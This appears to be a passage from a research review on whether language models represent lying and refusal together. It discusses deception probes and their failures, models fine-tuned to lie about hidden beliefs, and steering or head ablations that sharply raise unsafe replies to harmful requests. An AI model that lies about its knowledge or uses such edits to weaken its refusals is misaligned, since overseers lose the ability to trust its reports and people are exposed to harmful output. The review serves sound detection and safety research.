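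Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained several kinds of probe on data that included fabrications, which are lies that directly contradict the facts. Apart from probes that used a follow-up question, all had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19 on false denials, at both depths tested. A probe trained on the false denials themselves reached 0.94 to 0.95. The paper concludes that the model represents false denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The same results could also occur if the probe trained on false denials mainly detected denials, and the other probes scored denials as less deceptive than honest answers.

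Comparing only identical replies removes the effect of wording. Among Llama's replies, 78 lies and 112 honest ones read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. The upper limit for random directions was 0.733, so the probe still seems to detect something besides wording. But the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so the probe could be detecting the topic or difficulty of the question rather than the model's knowledge. Cooney and colleagues also report errors in the labels of the harm-pressure data. Al Zami and colleagues later built detectors from role-played personas and from what the model knows, partly to deal with these denials of knowledge.

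These failures have two possible explanations. Models may represent different kinds of deception differently, in which case each kind needs its own probe. Or the probes may have learned features that usually accompany deception in the training data, such as wording, negation or instructions, and fail where these are absent or reversed. In that case, the probes need better training data. The false denials favour the second explanation, because wording accounts for most of the probes' failure on them.

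### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether more specific probes work better. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the inserted statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 2.7 per cent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

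They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of on-policy replies:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

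Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception varies too much for a universal detector. The last row overstates the support for this, because picking the highest of 16 scores on each dataset raises the average even if the probes differ only by chance. To check, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance, so the differences are partly real. But a probe can suit a dataset because of the dataset's wording rather than its kind of deception.

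They tested the match directly with generated scenarios, each about one kind of deception. The probe for that kind ranked in the top three of the 16 probes in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the original probe in 12 cases. However, the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. This suggests that some kinds of deception share a signal, although the probes could also all be responding to something in the instructions.

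The largest improvement was on questions where a role gives the model a reason to lie about facts it knows. AUROC on these questions rose from 0.374 with the original probe to 0.697 with the best specific probe. In one example, the model played a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer, told to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving out information. When the model answered an awkward question truthfully, the original probe flagged the reply as deceptive and the probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe responds to replies that go against the role. If so, its AUROC was low because it had learned a correlate of deception, and the specific probe did better because it relied less on that correlate.

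Moustafa and colleagues varied the type of lie in the training data. They added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or a mixture of the three to the usual instruction pairs, then tested linear probes on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. No single type was best throughout, and the mixture was never the best. At a fifth of the model's depth, training on exaggeration worked best for the convincing game, fabrication for harm-pressure choice and omission for false denials. At two thirds of the depth, fabrication worked best for the convincing game and omission for both harm-pressure datasets.

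Layer depth also had inconsistent effects. From the earlier to the later layer, the AUROC of the simple linear probe trained with fabrications rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on the convincing game but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on harm-pressure choice. More complex probes did not consistently do better, nor did sparse-autoencoder features in a comparison on Gemma-2-27B, so the failures don't seem to come mainly from the probes being linear. The training data affected how well a probe did, but the pattern does not match any obvious division of lies into types. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

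### Lies told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the second explanation more directly by separating truth from the features that usually accompany it. They collected 8,916 replies from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The models wrote half of the replies as ordinary assistants and half while playing characters with false beliefs.

Most of the eight earlier probes that Von Klinski and colleagues tested separated the true answers from the false ones reasonably well. But every false answer followed a prompt describing a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the flat-earther, for example, gave the true answer about the Earth's shape in one version and the false answer in the other. A probe could then no longer tell the answers apart by detecting the prompt, but the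 model would not naturally give the true answer in that role.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another feature. In the compliance test, the model has to answer a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer breaks this rule while the wrong answer follows it. A probe for truth should favour "(13)" over "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6, and a probe for following instructions should do the reverse. The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama:

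| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios that give a character a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
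| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with added questions that the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception used the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about being deceptive, and it did badly on most of the other tests. The probes that scored below chance had therefore learned to classify replies that follow instructions as honest. This cue is useful in ordinary training data because chat models have learned to give true answers to factual questions.

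The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained. Its training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the factually wrong answer. Both answers appear in the data, each labelled by whether it is correct, so a probe can't succeed by detecting compliance. It can't rely on likelihood either, since the model gives more than 99 per cent of the probability to the wrong answer.

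This is good evidence that learned correlates caused many of the failures. With the same models and the same kind of probe, a change in training data was enough to detect false claims by 15 very different characters. If the models had represented each character's falsehoods separately, training on facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols should not have helped so much. The perfect score on the compliance test is weaker evidence, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with that feature in mind.

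The new probe may still depend on other features that correlate with lying. On Gemma-4, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" passed all three tests of conflicting features almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so its output must also depend on something besides compliance, likelihood and the character's beliefs. The tests also concern facts about the world, so they don't show whether the new probe would detect a false "I do not know", which is a statement about the model itself.

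### Truth signals under instructions to deceive

A probe trained on ordinary facts would also fail if the model's truth signal reversed whenever the model was told to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction, one to be truthful and one to be deceptive. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B still judged 92 per cent correctly under the deceptive instruction.

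Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted which word the model was supposed to output under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues take this to mean that the model still represents the facts and changes only the choice of word in later layers.

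Their result is also compatible with a reversed truth signal. Honest instructions tell the model to output "True" for true statements and "False" for false ones, and deceptive instructions tell it to do the opposite. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so a probe for the deceptive case can predict the instructed output with the same accuracy by detecting either the output itself or the truth of the statement with the sign reversed.

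Applying a probe trained under the neutral instruction to the deceptive case would separate these possibilities. If the probe still ranked true statements above false ones, the truth signal would have survived the deceptive instruction, whereas a reversed ranking would mean that the probe was tracking the planned answer. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe gives some evidence that the truth signal survives, because it works on answers that conflict with the instructions. However, it reads activations after the answer, when the model has already processed the claim being judged.

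Long and colleagues also compared average sparse-autoencoder features under truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions. In Llama, the features under truthful and deceptive instructions differed most around layers 10 to 15, while those under truthful and neutral instructions were similar. This shows that an instruction to deceive changes the model's state well before it answers. But the instructions contain different words, such as "honest" and "dishonest", so the features may represent the instruction rather than the act of lying. A deception probe trained on such instructions could work well on prompted lies but fail on a model that lies without being told to.

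### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested that case. They first had to establish that a fine-tuned model is lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe that appears to miss a lie by such a model may therefore be correct, because the statement was wrongly labelled as a lie.

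They trained 13 new models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. One model believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word forms, and its reasoning gives the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, although its reasoning states that it knows and should deny it.

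Cooney and colleagues compared these models with the original Qwen models when a prompt made them lie. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

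The use of small models can't explain the drop. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on prompted lies, and all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The probe may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, which the trained models no longer receive, or the models may represent trained lies differently from prompted ones. This result does not favour either explanation.

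### What remains after better training

Training probes on more varied data removes some of their failures on Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues first trained each linear probe on a single dataset, using five of the Llama datasets and the original instruction pairs. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of data a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the other datasets. When they trained on every dataset except the one used for testing, the average rose to 0.850, or 0.915 if they left out false denials of knowledge.

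The better result on unseen datasets suggests that at least some kinds of lie have related signals. It doesn't establish one common signal, because these datasets may also share correlates, and a pooled probe can combine several signals. The strongest evidence for separate representations comes from the generated scenarios of Natarajan and colleagues, where specific probes had an advantage that was chosen in advance, although several kinds of deception still seemed to share a signal. On present evidence, learned correlates explain more of the failures than differences in how models represent lies, but such differences could explain the rest.

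An experiment on false denials of knowledge could partly settle whether lies about the world and lies about a model's own knowledge share a representation, if it controlled for both the wording and the question. Researchers could invent two sets of harmless facts, teach each set to a different copy of a model, and instruct both copies to deny knowing any of the answers. Each question would then get the same denial twice, once as a lie and once as an honest reply. Each copy would lie about one set and be honest about the other, so a probe could not separate lies from honest replies by the question, the wording or the copy alone. If a probe trained on lies about the world could separate them, the two kinds of lie would share a signal. If only a probe trained on other false denials could do so, the case for separate representations would be much stronger.

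## Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

If two behaviours share a representation, steering one should change the other. But such a change does not by itself show that they share one, because steering easily produces side effects. Few people would consider brevity and harmfulness the same concept, yet when Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards shorter replies in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, the model's average rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests rose by 8 percentage points.

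### What a side effect can mean

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length α along the unit direction *a*. The activation's score along another unit direction *b* then changes by

α cos(*a*, *b*)

With α = 10 and a cosine of −0.25, the score falls by 2.5. If *b* controls refusal and the model refuses any request scoring above 2, a request that scored 4 drops to 1.5 and the model complies. A fairly small overlap can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. By the same formula, steering the opposite way should reverse the side effect.

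Other causes can produce the same change in behaviour:

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The steering damages the model in general | Test unrelated abilities, and add random vectors of the same length |
| The two signals are separate but affect a common later step, such as the decision to answer | Measure an earlier signal, such as whether the model still judges the request harmful |
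| One vector is stronger than the other | Compare vectors of equal length, or vectors with equal effects on their own targets |
| The second behaviour can change in only one direction | Use requests that the model refuses about half the time |

The shared later step matters most for refusal, because directions from very different kinds of refusal all make a model decline. A vector that acts on the decision to decline could reduce refusals without changing how the model represents harm.

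### Truthfulness edits that weaken refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on truth and refusal in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They worked mainly with the chat version of Llama-3-8B and tried three ways of making its answers more accurate. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of attention heads associated with true answers. TruthX uses an autoencoder to learn a "truthful" direction and steers the model along it as it runs. For the third method, the researchers trained a small addition to the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, which gave them a single hallucination direction, and then steered the model away from that direction.

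All three methods led to more unsafe replies on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject. For the third method, the paper gives results at several strengths. Positive strengths in this table mean steering away from hallucination:

| Strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
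| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the highest strength, the model gained 11.7 points of accuracy and gave unsafe replies to most of the harmful requests. Accuracy rose fairly steadily from strength 1, whereas the refusal rate stayed about the same until strength 2 and then fell sharply. A shared direction could cause this pattern if the refusal score fell steadily until many requests dropped below the threshold for refusal. Damage to the model that became serious only at high strength would produce the same pattern.

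Steering the other way can't distinguish the two, because the unsteered model gave unsafe replies to only about 4 of 500 AdvBench requests, which left almost no room for refusal to improve.

The side effect also appeared in larger models. With ITI, the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to 26, 9 and 21 per cent of AdvBench requests, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report rates for the unedited models, but *ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.19 per cent on AdvBench for the unedited 7-billion-parameter model. *ARREST* counted refusal phrases instead of using a language model as judge, but this difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

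### Whether the edits made the model more truthful

Some of the steered model's replies to harmful requests begin with malformed words such as "I'm't", which suggests that steering caused general damage. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare the hallucination direction with random directions of the same length, or test unrelated abilities at each steering strength. Without those checks, the higher TruthfulQA score is the main evidence that the steered model still worked properly.

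Their definition of truthfulness creates a second problem. It requires correct answers and also "minimizing unnecessary suppression of information", so a model can count as more truthful just by declining less. In their illustration, the model declines a loaded question about race and crime in one reply and gives crime rates for six groups in the "truthful" one. Four of the six figures have 444 before the decimal point, which suggests that the model invented them. The "truthful" reply is therefore probably no more accurate than the refusal.

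A direction for willingness to answer could explain part of the trade-off. It would reduce refusals and might also raise TruthfulQA scores if the test marks evasive answers as wrong. The unsteered model's accuracy of 14.4 per cent is much lower than the 34.8 per cent the same paper reports on a multiple-choice version. The two versions evidently measure different things, but the scores alone don't show whether evasive answers caused the gap.

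When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in earlier work, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly. This also counts against truth and refusal being opposite ends of one direction, because removing refusal should then make a model more truthful. A single direction does not fit both results, although different scoring could account for some of the conflict between them.

### Attention heads involved in both

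Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the source of the trade-off in the model's attention heads. They gave the model TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B, and disabled one head at a time. For each head they calculated

*C* = drop in log-probability of the wrong answer − drop in log-probability of the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, then *C* = 0.4. A positive value means the head favours the wrong answer, so they called such a head a hallucination head. They found refusal heads the same way, using 157 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options.

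Many heads appeared on both lists, and the truthfulness edit reduced the influence of both kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues then disabled the top 20 shared heads in the original model and increased the relative contribution of heads that did not support refusal. Unsafe replies rose substantially. The researchers conclude that the same heads carry hallucination and refusal information, so an edit that suppresses one also weakens the other.

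The choice of prompts makes an overlap more likely. All 157 harmful requests were ones that the model had already stopped refusing after the truthfulness edit, so the heads that matter for refusing them are especially likely to be heads that the edit affects. Both tests also require a single-letter answer, so a head that only helps the model choose between A and B could appear on both lists.

The size of the overlap should also be compared with what chance would produce. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random lists of 143 heads would share about 20 on average (143 × 143 / 1,024). An overlap of 20 heads therefore means little without the lengths of the lists.

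Mahmoud and colleagues selected the 20 heads partly for their contribution to refusal, so disabling them was expected to reduce refusals whether or not they also carried information about truth. The result therefore doesn't show whether the heads have both roles. A better test would disable the same heads and measure both refusals and the accuracy of written answers, then repeat both measurements with 20 refusal heads that were not on the hallucination list. If disabling either group reduced refusals but only disabling the shared heads affected accuracy, that would show that the shared heads have two roles.

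### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

One head can carry several signals along different directions, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate them. They collected the features that contributed most to refusals of about 200 harmful requests and those that contributed most to wrong answers on 500 commonsense questions. They discarded features that appeared in both groups and used the remaining refusal features to define a subspace.

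They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions. At each training step, they removed the part of the update *g* that lay in the refusal subspace:

*g*′ = *g* − projection of *g* onto the refusal subspace

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning by the same low-rank method, LoRA, and with a control that protects 100 random features per layer. In the last column, the training data contained one harmful example for every ten harmless ones.

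| Llama-3-8B | Commonsense accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies after training with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 0.8% | not applicable |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 80.8% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| Random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

This is the best-supported part of the paper. Protecting randomly chosen features helped little, so the selected ones must matter for refusal. The reported gain in accuracy is less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compare an average of 75.1 per cent across seven tasks with 56.2 per cent for another form of fine-tuning, but the seven scores they list for that other method average 68.7 per cent. The gain is therefore about 6 points rather than 19.

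The method discarded features common to refusal and hallucination and protected only those specific to refusal, which were enough to keep refusal working. Two signals can therefore be separable even when they occupy the same heads, which limits what we can conclude from the shared heads.

But Mahmoud and colleagues tested this protection on commonsense fine-tuning, not on the edits that had caused the trade-off. The protected model's TruthfulQA score rose from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent, a much smaller gain than steering produced. This doesn't show whether steering would still produce the larger gain if refusal stayed intact. Repeating the steering while holding the refusal features at their original values would answer that.

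### Side effects across many behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured a wider range of side effects. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering these behaviours as well as reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

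Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the behaviours they did not target. If one score rises by 0.30 and another falls by 0.10, the result is

√((0.30² + 0.10²) / 2) ≈ 0.22

The measure does not distinguish improvement from worsening. It shows how much steering changed the other behaviours, but not whether they changed in the direction expected from a shared representation.

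Suppressing refusal affected almost everything except a set of expert-level science questions. Most consistently, the models became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Refusal and sycophancy would be linked if both depend on whether the model resists the user. The link could also come from the later decision to decline, since a model that no longer declines has fewer ways to disagree.

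The effect on moral judgement varied by model. Accuracy on commonsense moral questions fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B. Reblitz-Richardson found the same difference between these models on another set of moral questions, which makes it more plausible that refusal and moral judgement share something in Llama specifically.

General damage to the model can't easily explain these results. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts, and reasoning scores moved by less than 2 per cent. However, a model can keep its reasoning ability and still lose a more fragile behaviour, such as politely contradicting a user.

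Hallucination steering generally had narrower side effects when it worked, but it also had less effect on its target. Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target behaviour by entanglement, so that a higher ratio means fewer side effects for the same improvement. These are the ratios in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Steering method | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, erased | 6.70 | 0.30 |
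| Difference of means, set to a typical value (ACE) | 7.91 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means from multiple-choice prompts, added | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Main axis of variation, added at one layer | 0.54 | 1.76 |
| Main axis of variation, added across layers | −0.29 | 0.20 |

A negative ratio means the target behaviour moved the wrong way. With the two methods that worked best on refusal, suppressing refusal had much smaller side effects, relative to the change in the target behaviour, than reducing hallucination did. The wide effects of refusal steering may therefore partly reflect how much it changed refusal, though the comparison is rough because the targets started at different levels.

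When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against contradicting a supplied text, the model also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, more biased and less accurate on moral questions. This resembles the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues found. However, the result comes from a setting that applied steering only to selected prompts but omitted the check on ordinary output, so damage to the model's general abilities may have caused these changes.

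Their hallucination test also differs from a test of truth, because in one part the model must answer from supplied text that contradicts what it has learned. Steering that improves this score may make the model follow its prompt more closely, even when the prompt is false. If so, it would be unsurprising if the model also followed harmful requests. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion between truth and compliance in lie detectors.

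Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have found the mechanism behind the side effects. They suggest that the cause may be superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated features overlap. If they are right, a side effect shows that two directions are not fully orthogonal, but not that the behaviours share a concept.

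### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If a vector weakens refusal only because of a small overlap, removing that overlap should restore refusal and leave the intended effect. Li and Kasneci tested this with vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and describing oneself as an AI. For a steering vector *v* and a unit direction *r*, they calculated

*u* = *v* − (*r*·*v*)*r*

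*v*′ = *u* |*v*| / |*u*|

The first line removes the part of *v* along *r*, and the second restores the original length. Take *v* = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0):

*r*·*v* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2

*u* = (2, 1, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

|*u*| = √(0.64 + 0.36 + 4) = √5 ≈ 2.24

*v*′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2) × 3/2.24 ≈ (1.07, −0.80, 2.68)

The new vector has no component along *r*, and its cosine with the original is 0.75. Because the new vector has the same length as *v*, the remaining part is about a third longer than it was inside *v*.

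Li and Kasneci first used the ordinary refusal direction as *r*. They then learned another direction for each vector by optimisation, with three aims: the model should refuse harmful requests, keep the intended change in behaviour and not refuse more harmless requests. They measured unsafe replies to plain harmful requests and under six kinds of attack on the safety training. The averages were:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
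|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction helped only modestly. Models have several refusal directions, so a vector can weaken refusal without overlapping much with the ordinary one. Removing the learned direction brought the rate close to the unsteered model's in Llama and below it in both Qwen models.

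The corrected vectors kept, on average, 105 per cent of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci suggest that the part they removed had been competing with the intended behaviour. A simpler explanation for the values above 100 per cent is that restoring the vector's length strengthens whatever remains.

The results for Qwen also show that the correction did more than remove a harmful part of the vector. The rate of unsafe replies fell below the level without steering, whereas a remaining vector with no effect on refusal would only have returned it to that level. The remaining vector must therefore promote refusal. This weakens the claim that each original vector contained one clean component for safety and another for behaviour, but the results still show that an experimenter can keep most of a vector's behavioural change while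 reversing its effect on refusal.

Llama's scores on school mathematics help to separate overlap from general damage. Adding the original vectors lowered them by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and adding the corrected ones lowered them by 6.2 to 7.2. The correction restored refusal but not mathematics, so general damage wasn't the only reason refusal had weakened.

Li and Kasneci also compared steering in both directions under one kind of attack. Adding the original vectors to Qwen2.5-7B raised the rate of unsafe replies by 16 points, and subtracting them lowered it by 12, as an overlap with refusal would predict. In Llama, adding the vectors raised the rate by 14 points, and subtracting them raised it by 13. Movement along one shared axis can't explain an increase in both cases. The steering seems to have disrupted refusal in Llama at least partly by pushing the activations away from their usual values.

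Adding a sycophancy vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale but increased unsafe replies by 10.6 percentage points. Such a small rise in sycophancy is very unlikely to explain the loss of safety. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the directions learned for the three main behaviours, the increase in unsafe replies fell to 4.7 points, so different vectors seem to weaken refusal in partly the same way.

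### One method for false and unsafe replies

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that false and unsafe replies have a common cause, representational misalignment, which they define as any difference between a model's activations and those of a better-behaved reference. They trained small networks to move the activations at one layer towards the reference. The reference for truth was the same model after it had read the correct answer, and the reference for safety was a version trained to refuse harmful requests.

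The method raised the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's factual accuracy on trivia questions from 10 to 49 per cent. With a separately trained network for safety, it reduced the share of AdvBench requests that the model failed to refuse from 44 to 27 per cent.

But the same repair method can work on unrelated faults. The definition of misalignment is so broad that it covers almost any bad reply, and the main results come from separate networks for truth and safety. To test whether the faults have a common cause, one could apply the truth network to harmful requests and the safety network to trivia questions. If each network improved only its own target behaviour, the two faults would share a method of correction but not a representation. If the truth network made the model less safe, this would support the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues describe and contradict the idea that the same correction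 fixes both faults.

### Honesty and open refusal

None of the four studies steers honesty itself. Steering a model away from a misconception it has absorbed corrects an error rather than preventing a lie, so the trade-off between truthfulness and refusal can't show that lying and refusing share a representation.

A direct comparison would take honesty, harmfulness and refusal directions from the same model and the same token. The honesty direction should come from honest replies and lies that the model wrote itself, with matched questions and wording. The experimenter would add each direction at equal length, along with random vectors, and measure lying, refusal and the model's judgement of harm on separate prompts. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task could measure the judgement of harm. If adding the honesty direction reduced refusals but left judgements of harm unchanged, honesty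 and refusal would probably overlap in the decision to answer. If it changed both, the overlap would extend to harmfulness.

The test should also distinguish open refusals from false excuses. "I won't help with that" is honest, so making a model more honest should not make it comply. But an honest model would have to replace a false "I do not know" with either the answer or an open refusal. A vector that affected only honesty should reduce false excuses without reducing open refusals. If both fell equally, the vector would more likely be changing the model's willingness to answer.

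## Personas as a possible common source

One hypothesis is that a model's persona, the character it is currently playing, links its signals for lying and refusal. The default persona is the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be. A model playing a swindler instead will probably lie, flatter and go along with harmful requests. The signals for lying and refusal could therefore change together whenever the persona changes, even if the model represents them separately.

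Mahadik and Skapars (2026) argue in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that a model predicts text better if it can infer what kind of person wrote it. They cite a proposal by Joshi and colleagues (2024) that truthful and untruthful authors form separate clusters in the training data. A model that infers an untruthful author would then tend to produce falsehoods on other subjects too.

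A simple model shows how this could link separate signals. Let *p* measure how far a persona is from the honest assistant, and suppose that

lying score = *p* + *e*

compliance score = *p* + *f*

where *e* and *f* are unrelated influences, and *p*, *e* and *f* vary independently with variance 1. Each score has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Within a single persona, *p* is constant and the correlation is 0. The two directions could be orthogonal throughout. The Mahalanobis cosine, which equals the correlation between two probes' scores, would still be 0.5 on data that mix personas. A common source could therefore produce partial transfer between probes without a shared direction.

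### Finding persona directions

Chen and colleagues (2025) made "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) credit this work with showing that linear directions can control character traits and that post-training can shift a model along them, often unexpectedly.

Lu and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model played the part and looked for the main axes along which these averages varied. In all three models, the first axis ran from fantastical characters to ones like a consultant or reviewer, with the default assistant near that end.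 They then defined the Assistant Axis as

*a* = mean(default assistant) − mean(other characters)

Traits such as "transparent" lie towards the assistant end of the axis and traits such as "subversive" towards the other, so the axis could plausibly affect both honesty and harmful conduct. When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a harmful character. They usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, so the axis doesn't work mainly by triggering refusals.

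Distance from the assistant is also a poor measure of bad conduct. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play a character in one turn and then sent it a harmful request. Its position on the axis in the first turn correlated with how often it then gave a harmful reply, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

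### A compliant persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a workshop paper, tested the link with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a compliant-persona direction from instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Their refusal direction came from harmful and harmless requests, so it may also contain harmfulness. They compared both with the Assistant Axis and a random direction at one layer:

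| Directions compared | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Compliant persona and random direction | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Zhong and Li read the first three rows as weak but real relationships, because every cosine with the random direction was below 0.045 in absolute value. This baseline is too lenient, since Reblitz-Richardson found that in the same two models, random directions matching the spread of the activations often had very high cosines. The values do show that the compliant persona direction is far from the opposite of the refusal direction.

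The interventions are more informative. Zhong and Li strengthened the compliant persona in the activations while the models read 313 harmful requests, then tried to restore refusal in several ways:

| Change to the activations | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona strengthened | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| The same, with refusal strengthened at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
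| The same, with refusal strengthened at a later layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| The same, with the persona direction removed at the layer where it was added | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| The same, with the persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

They conclude that the model computes its refusal signal as usual, but that the persona then controls, late in the computation, whether the signal affects the reply.

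The highest figure for Llama, 96.8 per cent, is weak evidence for this order because removing a vector at the layer where the experimenter has just added it largely undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and refusals still recovered. Removing a random direction had no such effect, so the suppression depended on the persona component at that point.

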